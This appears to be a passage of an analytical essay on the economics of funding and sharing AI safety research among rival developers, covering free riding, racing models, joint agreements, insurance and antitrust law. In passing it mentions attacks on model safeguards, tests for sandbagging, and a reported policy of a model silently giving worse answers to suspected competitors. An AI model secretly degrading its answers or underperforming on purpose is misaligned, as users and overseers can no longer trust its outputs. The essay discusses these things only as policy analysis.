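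Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities raise a different problem because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, they involve information that is sensitive for national security. Developers might share these tests with each other privately, but publishing them could help people who want to build such weapons.

Companies find attacks, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards, while testing their own models, so sharing reports of them also takes little extra work. A rival that reads the report can block the attack. The company that shares it gives up the chance to win customers if the attack would have embarrassed only the rival, but avoids damage to itself if the public would have blamed the whole industry. Attackers can read a published report too, so the company would want to fix its own model first and might prefer to warn rivals privately.

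Training methods are the hardest case. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. A company that had kept it secret would have had a safer and more useful product than its rivals. Other training methods have little commercial value. Teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve agents wins few customers, and may lose some if the model also refuses innocent chemistry questions. The advantage a developer gives up by sharing a training method therefore varies widely. Training methods would also make rivals' models safer directly, whereas a test only shows that something is wrong.

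Inspection tools fall in between. Current tools are too unreliable to improve products much, but a tool that could explain why a model makes mistakes would be valuable to any company selling models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be especially well suited to this research, because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. If academics would soon find similar tools, a company loses little by publishing its own, but it also has less reason to pay to develop them.

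The safest research to share may be work that is useful only when rivals take part. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on shared protocols and on verification mechanisms, which would let one party check another's claims about its AI, may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rival states. Companies, like governments, worry about strengthening a rival. A verification method does almost nothing for a rival's product, and it has little value to its inventor until others agree to use it.

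Self-interested developers are therefore likely to be more willing to release tests and attack reports than the training methods that would most improve the safety of their rivals' models.

### What a company gets besides safety

Safety research can also benefit the company that does it in ways that have nothing to do with catastrophe. If Bᵢ is the value of these private by-products, the condition for funding and releasing the research becomes

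Vᵢ + Bᵢ > C + Lᵢ

In the example, by-products worth more than $50 million would change the first developer's decision. But they may only give it a reason to do the research, not to publish it. The company gets a better product from the research whether or not it publishes, and publishing gives away an advantage that comes mainly from that product.

Reputation and recruitment are different because they often depend on publication. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that lets them publish may attract better people or pay them less. If publishing safety research saved a company $1 million a year on each of 50 researchers, the savings would cover the $50 million shortfall in the first year. A company may also win business customers or regulators' goodwill by appearing responsible.

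However, the wish for credit may lead companies to choose the wrong research. Customers and job applicants can't easily tell how much a paper reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so companies have a reason to publish what looks impressive. *Safetywashing* is named for the practice of presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. Companies that do this would seem to share a lot of safety research when most of it is product research.

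In Tsoy's analysis, an AI provider can charge more for a safer model because it reduces accident costs for the firms that build on it. This holds even if accidents don't damage the provider's own reputation. Each firm's accident costs fall as total safety training rises, counting both the provider's work and the firm's own. If the provider does more, the firms do less by the same amount, until they are doing none. Extra work by the provider makes the final products safer only after that point.

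The firms' own safety work is a good example of an exclusive benefit. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products, rated 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In his formulas, 57% of what a firm gains by lowering its accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits, so the firm gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry does. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and they would be reluctant to share the results. If all five got the same improvement, each would keep only 43% of what it would have gained from having it alone.

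The leading developers resemble Tsoy's provider more than his firms, so two of his extensions matter for them. He argues that competition among providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, as long as customers face switching costs. He doesn't consider providers using one another's safety research, so his analysis can't show whether they would share it. He also finds that moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider wouldn't change investment, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees. Adding new liability could raise investment, but it would also reduce profits, and investment could fall if safety work can prevent few of the accidents.

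Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his mechanism would probably not work for them. A travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't give customers bad legal advice, because the agency bears the cost. It has no similar reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because it would get the benefit of the lower risk whichever model it bought.

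## What new entrants and fragmentation change

The examples so far have kept the same five developers. If a sixth enters, or one of the five breaks up, the amount of shared safety research may fall to nothing or may not change. The result depends mainly on the largest stake in dollars, which can stay the same while the largest share falls.

### Four changes to the five-developer example

On the logarithmic curve, a developer that pays alone spends its share times S. If S is $1 billion, the five developers would each spend $400, $250, $150, $120 and $80 million if they paid alone. A developer's stake at any given level of research is proportional to this amount.

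A developer gains by paying alone only if its part of S is more than about 2.7 times m, the least spending that produces anything useful. That threshold is $272 million for the earlier m of $100 million, and $54 million for the lower m of $20 million added in the table.

| | Largest share | Supply if m is $20 million | Supply if m is $100 million | Group optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five developers | 40% | $400 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |
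| The first developer splits into equal halves | 25% | $250 million | 0 | $1,000 million |
| Ten equal developers | 10% | $100 million | 0 | $1,000 million |
| An entrant takes a fifth of every stake | 32% | $320 million | $320 million | $1,000 million |
| An entrant adds $250 million to S and takes nothing from the others | 32% | $400 million | $400 million | $1,250 million |

If the first developer splits, the second becomes the largest and the supply of research falls to $250 million. If m is $100 million, supply falls to zero, because $250 million of research would be worth only about $229 million to the second developer. The split also leaves no single developer willing to fund the $300 million project that is worth $1 billion to the group. Two developers could fund it only if they agreed to share the cost.

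Ten equal developers would fund at most $100 million of research. With m at $20 million, each would gain by paying for all of it, so each might wait for another to do so. If the research is a single project, it goes unfunded about 59% of the time in the mixed-strategy equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma.

Both kinds of entry leave the first developer with a 32% share and the entrant with 20%, but supply differs by $80 million. An entrant that takes a fifth of every stake cuts the first developer's part of S to $320 million, whereas one that brings its own stake leaves it at $400 million.

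When the entrant brings its own stake, the amount of research stays the same, but it falls from 40% to 32% of the optimum because the optimum rises when one more company benefits. Nobody loses, and if m is $100 million, the entrant gets research worth about $347 million for free. As Olson noted of cheap goods, the original provider has no reason to provide more when others join, unless it forms an organisation to share the costs. His claim that larger groups fall further short of the optimum is correct here.

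Ordinary measures of concentration are therefore a poor guide to supply. Competition authorities often add up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 2,658 for the original five developers and 2,101 after either kind of entry. If the second and third developers merged, the index would rise to 3,408, but supply would stay at $400 million because the merged company would only match the first developer's share.

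Entry can also increase the supply of safety research. An entrant whose part of S is worth $500 million would want more research than the first developer does and would pay for $500 million of it, so the first developer could stop paying. This transition may not go smoothly, because a leader that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to start a research programme that takes years, and the rival has no reason to start one while the leader is still paying.

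### When larger groups supply more

Olson also thought that larger groups get less of a collective good in absolute terms. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that this is not always true. He separated an income effect, which can raise supply as a group grows, from a congestion effect, which can lower it. Supply rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones.

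The earlier example of developers with limited budgets shows how the income effect works. Each developer wanted total spending on shared research to equal the amount it had left for its own projects. With n developers, total research is then their combined budget divided by n + 1. Suppose that each new developer brings a budget of $600 million:

| Developers | Research per developer | Total research | Share of the group optimum |
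|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | $400 million | 67% |
| 5 | $100 million | $500 million | 33% |
| 10 | $55 million | $545 million | 18% |

Each developer cuts its own spending as others join, but by less than the others add, because the free research leaves it richer. (The last column assumes the simplest preferences that produce this behaviour, under which the optimum is half the combined budget.) Total research grows only if the entrants bring new money. If the same $1.2 billion is divided among more companies, the total falls from $400 million with two developers to $200 million with five and $109 million with ten.

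In the logarithmic example, an entrant with its own stake does not change supply because there is no income effect. Chamberlin's analysis also leaves out fixed costs. He notes that a group's size does not affect whether it can overcome them without cooperating. That fits the table of four changes, where set-up costs stop the research only when the largest stake shrinks.

A different reason for larger groups to do better is that each member's effort may become more expensive the more it does. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model groups that compete for a prize, where a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. The prize is partly public, meaning that each member's benefit doesn't depend on the size of the group, and partly private, meaning that the members divide it. Let θ be the public fraction of the benefit as a member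 sees it, and α the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. A larger group is more likely to win whenever

θ ≥ 1 − α

If α is more than 1, this holds even for an entirely private prize. Olson's result is certain for groups of every size only when α and θ are both zero.

If each of the ten equal developers' costs rise with the square of the research it does, so that α is 1, the ten together supply exactly as much research as a single developer that received the whole benefit. Each gets only a tenth of the benefit of another unit, but it also does only a tenth as much research as the single developer would, and at that level another unit costs a tenth as much.

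It is unclear how steeply costs rise for an AI company. Esteban and Ray expect the effect to be weaker for rich groups, which can contribute money they raise at a nearly constant cost, than for groups that contribute their own time. The leading developers can raise a great deal of money, which puts them near Olson's case. But each has a limited number of people who can do safety research, and each additional researcher moved from product work is probably a greater loss to the company. The model also assumes that no member is willing to provide the good alone, so it applies to what happens after a privileged group has lost its funder, not to whether the group will lose it.

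When contributing takes very little effort, a larger group simply produces more contributions. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a power cut, which someone nearly always reports, and the company gets more calls when the cut affects more people. Reports of attacks on a model's safeguards are probably similar, because they are easy to share and more developers will find more attacks.

### Entry, open models and changes of leader

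*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) can help identify which of the changes in the table best describes the AI industry. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because training a model costs a lot, running it costs little, and talent, data and computing power are scarce. They expected intense competition among models behind the leading ones.

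In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Few companies can pay that, but their ranking has changed more than their number. In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader and thought first-mover advantages were high. Investors now value Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, while Inflection AI, which had Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

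Anthropic's rise doesn't seem to have shrunk OpenAI's stake. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half in 2026, even as Anthropic overtook it. Anthropic looks more like a rival that brings its own stake than one that takes a fifth of everyone else's, although nobody knows what OpenAI would be worth without Anthropic. When the market is growing this quickly, a company's stake can grow each year even as its market share falls. If growth slowed, new companies would have to take more of their customers from existing ones.

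The type of entrant also matters. When SpaceX entered through xAI, its rocket and satellite businesses added a large stake in safety that it had not taken from any AI company. A start-up has little to lose at first and may later grow by taking rivals' customers. This difference matters less for an accident that hurts only the AI industry, because SpaceX's other businesses would survive it.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lower developers' stakes in a way that none of the four changes captures. They trail the best closed models, but they put pressure on prices by giving customers an alternative. The value that leading developers lose then goes mostly to their customers, who are far too numerous to fund research together. If price competition halved every developer's stake, supply in the example would fall from $400 million to $200 million with m at $20 million, and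 to zero with m at $100 million. The $200 million would still be 40% of the developers' own optimum, because that optimum would also halve. Everyone else would stand to gain as much from the research as before.

Companies also try to keep others out, as Olson's account of exclusive goods predicts. Konwinski describes a 2026 Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it.

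### One success in research, many careful companies in adoption

The examples so far have added up everyone's spending, as if every dollar of research were equally useful. Economists consider two other rules for combining contributions. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and the first good one is enough.

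Free riding should be least common for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, because a member that does less also gets less. It should be most common for best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, because a smaller one is wasted. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested both kinds of good, and goods whose level is the sum of all contributions, in laboratory games where players moved one after another. The results strongly confirmed this ordering.

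Safety research is often close to a best-shot good, meaning that the group's benefit depends on the best single contribution. For example, a second, weaker test for sandbagging adds little to a reliable one. Some research is cumulative, since a tool for inspecting models can build on earlier ones. In either case, the amount of research the group gets depends on the member with the largest stake, so entrants with small stakes don't reduce it by free riding.

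Adoption is closer to a weakest-link problem, so the smallest stake matters most. Suppose the industry is only as safe as its least careful developer, and each developer has to pay for its own safeguards. Suppose also that the logarithmic curve now gives the value of the lowest level of spending, with m at $20 million. The fifth developer, which has the smallest stake, stops at $80 million, and the others match it because spending more would not make the industry safer. The best level for the group would be $200 million each, which five developers with equal stakes could reach without any free riding.

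The four changes have different effects under this rule. Splitting the first developer changes nothing, since the fifth developer still stops at $80 million. Ten equal developers would each spend $100 million, which is the best amount for a group of ten. An entrant that takes a fifth of every stake lowers the level to $64 million, and one that brings a $250 million stake of its own leaves it at $80 million. But an entrant whose part of S is worth only $50 million would spend nothing, and the whole group would lose its protection.

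The first developer therefore has a reason to pay for its smaller rivals' safeguards. When the level is $80 million, raising it by a dollar is worth $5 to the first developer and costs it $2, one for itself and one for the fifth developer, because the other three would match the increase on their own. It would keep raising the level to about $133 million, where it would also be paying for the last part of the fourth developer's spending. A privileged group could in this way provide some adoption as well as research, as long as the small developers didn't cut their own spending in response.

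AI safety depends less on the weakest participant than a sea wall does, because one careless company doesn't make the others' care worthless. In the earlier example, a method that all five developers adopt cuts the total risk of extinction from about 1% to 0.5%. If a sixth developer then enters, ignores the method and has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, the total returns to about 1%.

But the method is still worth nearly as much to the company that paid for it. Without it, the total risk would now be about 1.5%, so the research still removes about half a percentage point. A careless entrant substantially reduces the incentive to fund research only if it is so dangerous that the others' care hardly matters. If the entrant alone had a 50% chance of causing extinction, the research would be worth about half as much.

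Small companies have little to lose and may face a high safety tax, so they are the least likely developers to adopt a costly method, even one they can read for free. Open-weight models make the problem worse because, as Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on them after release. A company can adopt every published safety method and still be unable to control how its model behaves once others have downloaded and changed it.

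### More teams in a race

Entrants may also make the existing developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has an AI-building capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

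If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth s × e each time it changes the winner. But it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

so safety falls as the number of teams rises. If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

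The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies its formulas with e = 0.5.

| What teams know | Risk with 2 teams, μ = 1 | Risk with 5 teams, μ = 1 | Risk with 2 teams, μ = 6 | Risk with 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
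| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams know nobody's capability or everyone's. It does reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Leading AI companies publish their models' test scores and can try each other's products, so the case where teams know everyone's capability is probably the most realistic. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to change the number of teams, and that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations.

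The model doesn't include shared research, but it is easy to add. A published method that halves the lead a team gives up for each unit of safety is equivalent to doubling μ. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, this lowers the risk from 67% to 45%, nearly the same reduction as going from five teams to two. On these numbers, a leader that funds such a method could offset most of the danger from three additional teams.

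The percentages depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the race has one finish line, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team dislikes every other team's success equally. A disaster is also equally bad for all teams, so the model has no small company with little to lose. The authors say the model could be changed by varying the enmities, making information about capabilities imprecise, or replacing the equilibrium with a process that unfolds over time.

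A reader in a later forum discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. This is a good objection for mistakes that customers would notice, but a much weaker one for a rare catastrophe, since an AI system could sell well for years before causing one. Jensen and colleagues' later model, in which any developer can cause the disaster, not just the winner, is probably closer to the present industry.

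### Is concentration desirable?

Vipra and Korinek see a safety argument for concentration, since a company with fewer competitors may take more account of the risks of accidents and misuse. The examples above support this, because a company with a larger stake funds more shared research, and companies usually cut fewer corners when fewer of them are racing.

They also list the costs of monopoly. A monopolist can restrict supply, raise prices and influence its regulators, and a single model used throughout the economy spreads its flaws just as widely. Shared safety research can cause a similar problem even when there are many developers. If every company relies on the same free method and it has a hidden defect, all of their models may fail in the same way, and the five independent risks in the earlier example become one.

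Konwinski makes the broader case against concentration. He takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on the most capable models and which lines of research to allow. He writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". He also thinks safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. University researchers mostly can't do this for the best AI systems because they lack access.

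His argument about unaccountable power doesn't depend on whether a dominant company would fund more safety research. Someone could accept that it would and still think the benefit doesn't justify giving it that much power. This is probably the strongest objection to relying on a privileged group, because a company large enough to fund safety research for everyone is also large enough to have a great deal of power over them.

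A related complaint is that a few companies will try too few approaches. Suppose that several $100 million projects each depend on an assumption with a 50% chance of being right, and that each project succeeds 40% of the time if its assumption is right. If a leader funds four projects that all share one assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. Three projects with independent assumptions have a 49% chance, for $100 million less. Funding more varied projects can therefore make up for some loss of funding.

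Entry doesn't necessarily provide this variety. In the basic example, the largest developer pays for all the shared research before and after a company enters, so there is still only one independent funder. Entrants try different approaches only if they have their own reasons to do research, such as better products or credit with potential recruits. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, cite a theorem that diverse groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of more able ones. They use it to argue for sending users' questions to many specialised models, an approach that suits Martian, the company where several of them work. They also warn that leading companies have reasons to under-report risks to release models sooner. But they attribute this to intense competition in a market where the winner may take nearly everything, so the warning is at least as much an argument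 against racing as against concentration.

Asawa and Gonzalez think both camps have legitimate concerns. The companies know the most about the dangers, but they could use safety arguments to promote regulation that keeps competitors out. Outside evaluators already examine some models, though the companies decide who gets access, what they may study and how much they may publish. Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, that would work on advanced models and share knowledge without releasing everything.

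This proposal is attractive because many organisations can check leading models even if only a few companies train them. A few developers with large stakes could fund research for everyone while many outsiders looked for its mistakes. Konwinski's version is more ambitious. He proposes a research commons with enough computing power to work at the same level as the leading companies, although he accepts that it would not match their budgets. If the commons trained its own leading models, it would add a team to the race, though that team would have less reason to care who wins.

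## Agreements among a few firms to pay for common research

At the valuations used earlier, a $2.5 billion project that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $1.63 billion to Anthropic and $1.25 billion to OpenAI. Neither company would pay for it alone, but together they would gain about $380 million by splitting the cost. This makes them one of Olson's intermediate groups, in which coordination determines whether the project gets funded.

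### Why the outcome is uncertain

The $450 million project in the five-developer example illustrates the coordination problem. The first two developers could pay for it together, with the first covering anything from $200 million to $400 million. The first could also share the cost with any one of the other three, and the second, third and fourth could fund it without the first. No single developer is essential, so each can hope that the others will pay.

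This is less true of the $850 million project. Without the first developer, the other four would get only $600 million of value from it, and without the second they would get $750 million. Both amounts are less than the project's cost, so neither developer can expect a free ride and both have a clear reason to join. An expensive project may therefore be easier to agree on than a cheaper one, although the five developers would share a net gain of only $150 million rather than $550 million. The fourth and fifth could still hold out, because the project would be worth paying for without either of them.

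When research needs money every year, firms can also cheat on the agreement. Suppose benefits follow the logarithmic curve and m, the smallest useful amount of spending, is $200 million, so that no developer would pay alone. If all five contribute in proportion to their shares, they fund $1 billion a year, and the second developer pays $250 million for about $402 million of benefit. If it secretly stops paying, total research falls to $750 million, but its own benefit falls only to about $330 million. This leaves it about $178 million a year better off until the others find out.

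Suppose the others stop funding the research for good once they notice a broken promise. If developers discount future money at 20% a year, the second will keep its promise only if it expects the others to notice within about 3.4 years, and the fifth only if it expects them to notice within about 2.8 years. The threat against the fifth is also less believable, since the others would lose far more by abandoning the research than by continuing without its 8%.

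AI companies can't see most of each other's spending, so five separate programmes would be hard to police. A single project with its own staff and bank account would be easier, because the members would know who had paid.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Firms can coordinate through a pledge that binds only if enough others join. Suppose each developer offers 45% of its stake towards the $450 million project, on condition that all five sign. The table also shows what would happen if they split the cost equally.

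| Developer | Stake | Pledge of 45% | Net gain | Net gain if each pays $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400 million | $180 million | $220 million | $310 million |
| Second | $250 million | $112.5 million | $137.5 million | $160 million |
| Third | $150 million | $67.5 million | $82.5 million | $60 million |
| Fourth | $120 million | $54 million | $66 million | $30 million |
| Fifth | $80 million | $36 million | $44 million | −$10 million |

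A developer that signs takes no risk, because it pays nothing if anyone else refuses. Once four developers have signed, the project depends on the fifth. As long as everyone believes the condition will be enforced, signing is never worse than refusing.

But the developers may not believe the condition. If the fifth developer refuses, the other four would still gain $470 million by writing a new contract without it, and the fifth knows this. The condition works only if the developers can commit to dropping a project they would still like to do.

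The pledges could instead bind once they add up to $450 million, whoever makes them. A developer whose money was needed to reach the total would not cut its pledge, because the project would not go ahead without it. Almost any division of the cost would therefore be stable once the developers had reached it, as long as nobody pledged more than its stake. It is also stable for everyone to pledge nothing, since no developer would offer the whole $450 million alone. Conditional pledges protect developers from paying into a project that never gets finished, but the developers still have to bargain over who pays what.

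Matching pledges suit research that can be done at different scales. Suppose m is $200 million and the second developer promises 50 cents for every dollar the first one spends. Each dollar the first spends now buys $1.50 of research, so it keeps spending until the total reaches $600 million. The first pays $400 million and gains about $39 million, and the second pays $200 million and gains about $75 million. Without the match, there would be no research.

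The second developer would prefer to offer less. At a match of about 36 cents, the first developer barely finds it worthwhile to take part, total research is $544 million, and the second gains $106 million. If the second offers any less, it gets nothing, and it has to guess where that minimum is. If the other four developers followed Olson's cost-sharing rule and together added $1.50 to each of the first's dollars, in proportion to their shares, the total would reach the group optimum of $1 billion.

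### Dues and benefits for members

Olson's solution for larger groups was the selective incentive. An association, for example, can charge dues and give its members something that outsiders don't get. Published research can't serve as one, because a company that leaves can still read the papers, so the other benefits of membership have to be worth more than the dues.

One such benefit is seeing results early. In the example, each developer's dues are 45% of its stake. If the benefits of the research arrive evenly over two years, outsiders would have to get the results about 11 months late for paying the dues to be the better choice. Their models would be less safe during those months, which could hurt the members as much as anyone. A vote on which projects to fund would be a safer benefit to withhold, though it may not be worth $36 million to the fifth developer.

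If the association charged equal dues, the fifth developer would refuse to pay even if its refusal stopped the project (last column of the table). Dues in proportion to stakes avoid this, but companies have a reason to understate their stakes if they know the figures will set their dues. Revenue or market value would be harder to manipulate as a basis for dues.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that covers every developer has to pay when any of them causes an accident, so it has a reason to fund research that makes them all safer. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers in some industries have paid for safety research and enforced private safety codes.

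In Olson's terms, the insurer takes on part of every developer's stake. If one insurer bore 60% of each developer's losses in the example where m is $200 million, it would fund $600 million of research and gain about $59 million. An intermediate group would then become privileged, because one member would gain by funding research on its own.

Funding research through insurance works best with a single insurer, because competing insurers would free ride on each other's research. Trout recommends one specialised insurer to cover the few major AI developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, which belongs to its policyholders. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless lawmakers require the coverage, and he would forbid a developer to meet that requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns. The need for a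 legal requirement removes much of the appeal of the privileged-group argument, which was supposed to make compulsion unnecessary.

Insurance also makes the insured company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer has to counter this by monitoring its customers, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout acknowledges that insurers often fail at this, and critics have found cases where they underpriced risks to win business or rewarded box-ticking. An insurer also can't lose more than the policy limit, and it would have no claims to pay after an extinction. It would therefore fund research on large accidents that people survive, which may also help prevent extinction but wouldn't be aimed at it.

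### Joint bodies in other industries

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The accident had threatened all of them, so each operator had a stake in how the others ran their plants. American electric utilities also have a joint research institute, EPRI. The parallel with AI is limited because utilities that serve different areas lose few customers by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

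Firms could use an agreement to share research to slow that research down. In 1969 the US government charged American car companies with doing this to research on smog control. Slowing it might have suited them. A driver gets very little of the benefit of his own car's cleaner exhaust, so a company that developed a good device would win few customers with it, and the device might show regulators that every company could fit one.

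AI developers could have the same motive. If one company showed that an expensive safeguard worked, governments might require all of them to use it. A joint research body that chose its projects by consensus could avoid those most likely to lead to regulation, and nobody outside would find out what it hadn't studied. This is probably the best reason to want members to keep their own research programmes and freedom to publish, even if that means some duplication.

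A second reason for caution is that, in the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model, planning research together leads firms to do more of it only if over half of it would leak to rivals anyway.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer, lists these members in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and describes the forum as useful for agreeing on high-level principles, speaking jointly on policy and sharing some information. The forum also has a fund for independent safety research.

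In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information, which it called the first of its kind. The agreement is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequences. In a group of six, the others would probably notice, and that may be enough to get members to make small contributions, such as warnings about a new attack on a model's safeguards. It is much less likely to get them to fund a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

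The Forum's 2025 members included Anthropic and OpenAI, whose combined stakes would cover the $2.5 billion project, so the two companies could in principle use the Forum to sign a contract to fund it. The members did not include any Chinese developer or xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and has a stake of about the same size. These companies could use published results without paying.

Felstead thinks direct deals between companies can allow closer cooperation than a forum, with binding commitments and shared staff and equipment. He says companies could pool computing power for safety testing, which would help smaller companies and stop safety work from losing out when resources are short. They could also build models together purely for safety research.

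### What antitrust law allows

The main legal obstacle in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose. They usually judge the rest by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases.

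The table gives Felstead's view of what the developers might do together.

| Joint work | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building test models together | Low; a court would probably uphold it under the rule of reason |
| Exchanging research that also reveals release dates or pricing plans | Higher, because it can help companies collude |
| Agreeing on minimum prices so that everyone can afford safety research | Illegal in itself |
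| Agreeing that one company will serve businesses and another consumers | Illegal in itself |
| A contract to pause development when a model fails a safety test | Considerable; it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Promising a shared auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Also risky, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing alone, with no agreement | Low |
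| Pausing because a law requires it | None |

The third row bears most directly on funding. The law doesn't let companies defend a price floor as a way to protect safety research, even though a price war may lead them to cut it. They can agree to share the cost of a project, but each has to find its own share of the money in a competitive market.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, since amended and renamed, reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the DOJ and the FTC of the venture, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. A venture that wins such a case may also recover its legal fees.

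Joint design of safety tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks probably qualify for protection. But the protection applies to making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. The law also excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products, as well as most exchanges of information about prices and costs. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that the law gives only partial protection to agreements to slow AI development.

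These rules leave firms a lot of room to pay for common research. The five developers could set up a company, put $450 million into it, run the project and publish the results, and this seems to fit the 1984 law quite well. The remaining problem is doubt about liability. The fifth developer gains only $44 million from the project, so a 5% chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages would be enough to keep it out.

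### Felstead's proposals

Felstead accepts that legitimate safety collaboration may not break existing law, and that most of it would probably survive a challenge. He argues for reform because uncertainty alone can deter companies. His main proposals are:

- **Widen the 1984 law.** Congress could let companies agree to pause development in response to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.
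- **Exempt some information sharing.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from the most capable AI models, which he supports.
- **Replace the withdrawn guidelines.** The DOJ and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. New ones could include a safe harbour for AI safety research.
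- **Use business review letters.** A company can ask the DOJ whether it would sue over a planned collaboration. The DOJ can say that it doesn't intend to, that it would, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that fear of the third answer explains why no AI company seemed to have asked.

The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much. They presumed joint research to be lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it, and there might be none if every leading developer joined the same project. A new safe harbour would have to depend on the type of research instead of the number of rivals.

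Guidance is quicker than legislation but weaker, because it covers only what the two agencies intend to do, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The first proposal also would not help fund research, because companies that want to pay for research together don't need permission to pause.

### The argument over antitrust in 2026

The DOJ and FTC began a public inquiry into new collaboration guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked which topics and new technologies needed guidance, and mentioned information sharing as an example. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an advocacy group, asked in its comment for guidance on AI safety and security.

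Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, declined to discuss that arrangement but said such activity was "certainly something that we monitor". If Bloomberg's report is right, legal doubt did not stop three rivals from cooperating to protect their own products.

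The issue became much more public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. A few days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to get an exemption through Congress. The companies' request may have been broader than Amodei's wording suggests, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

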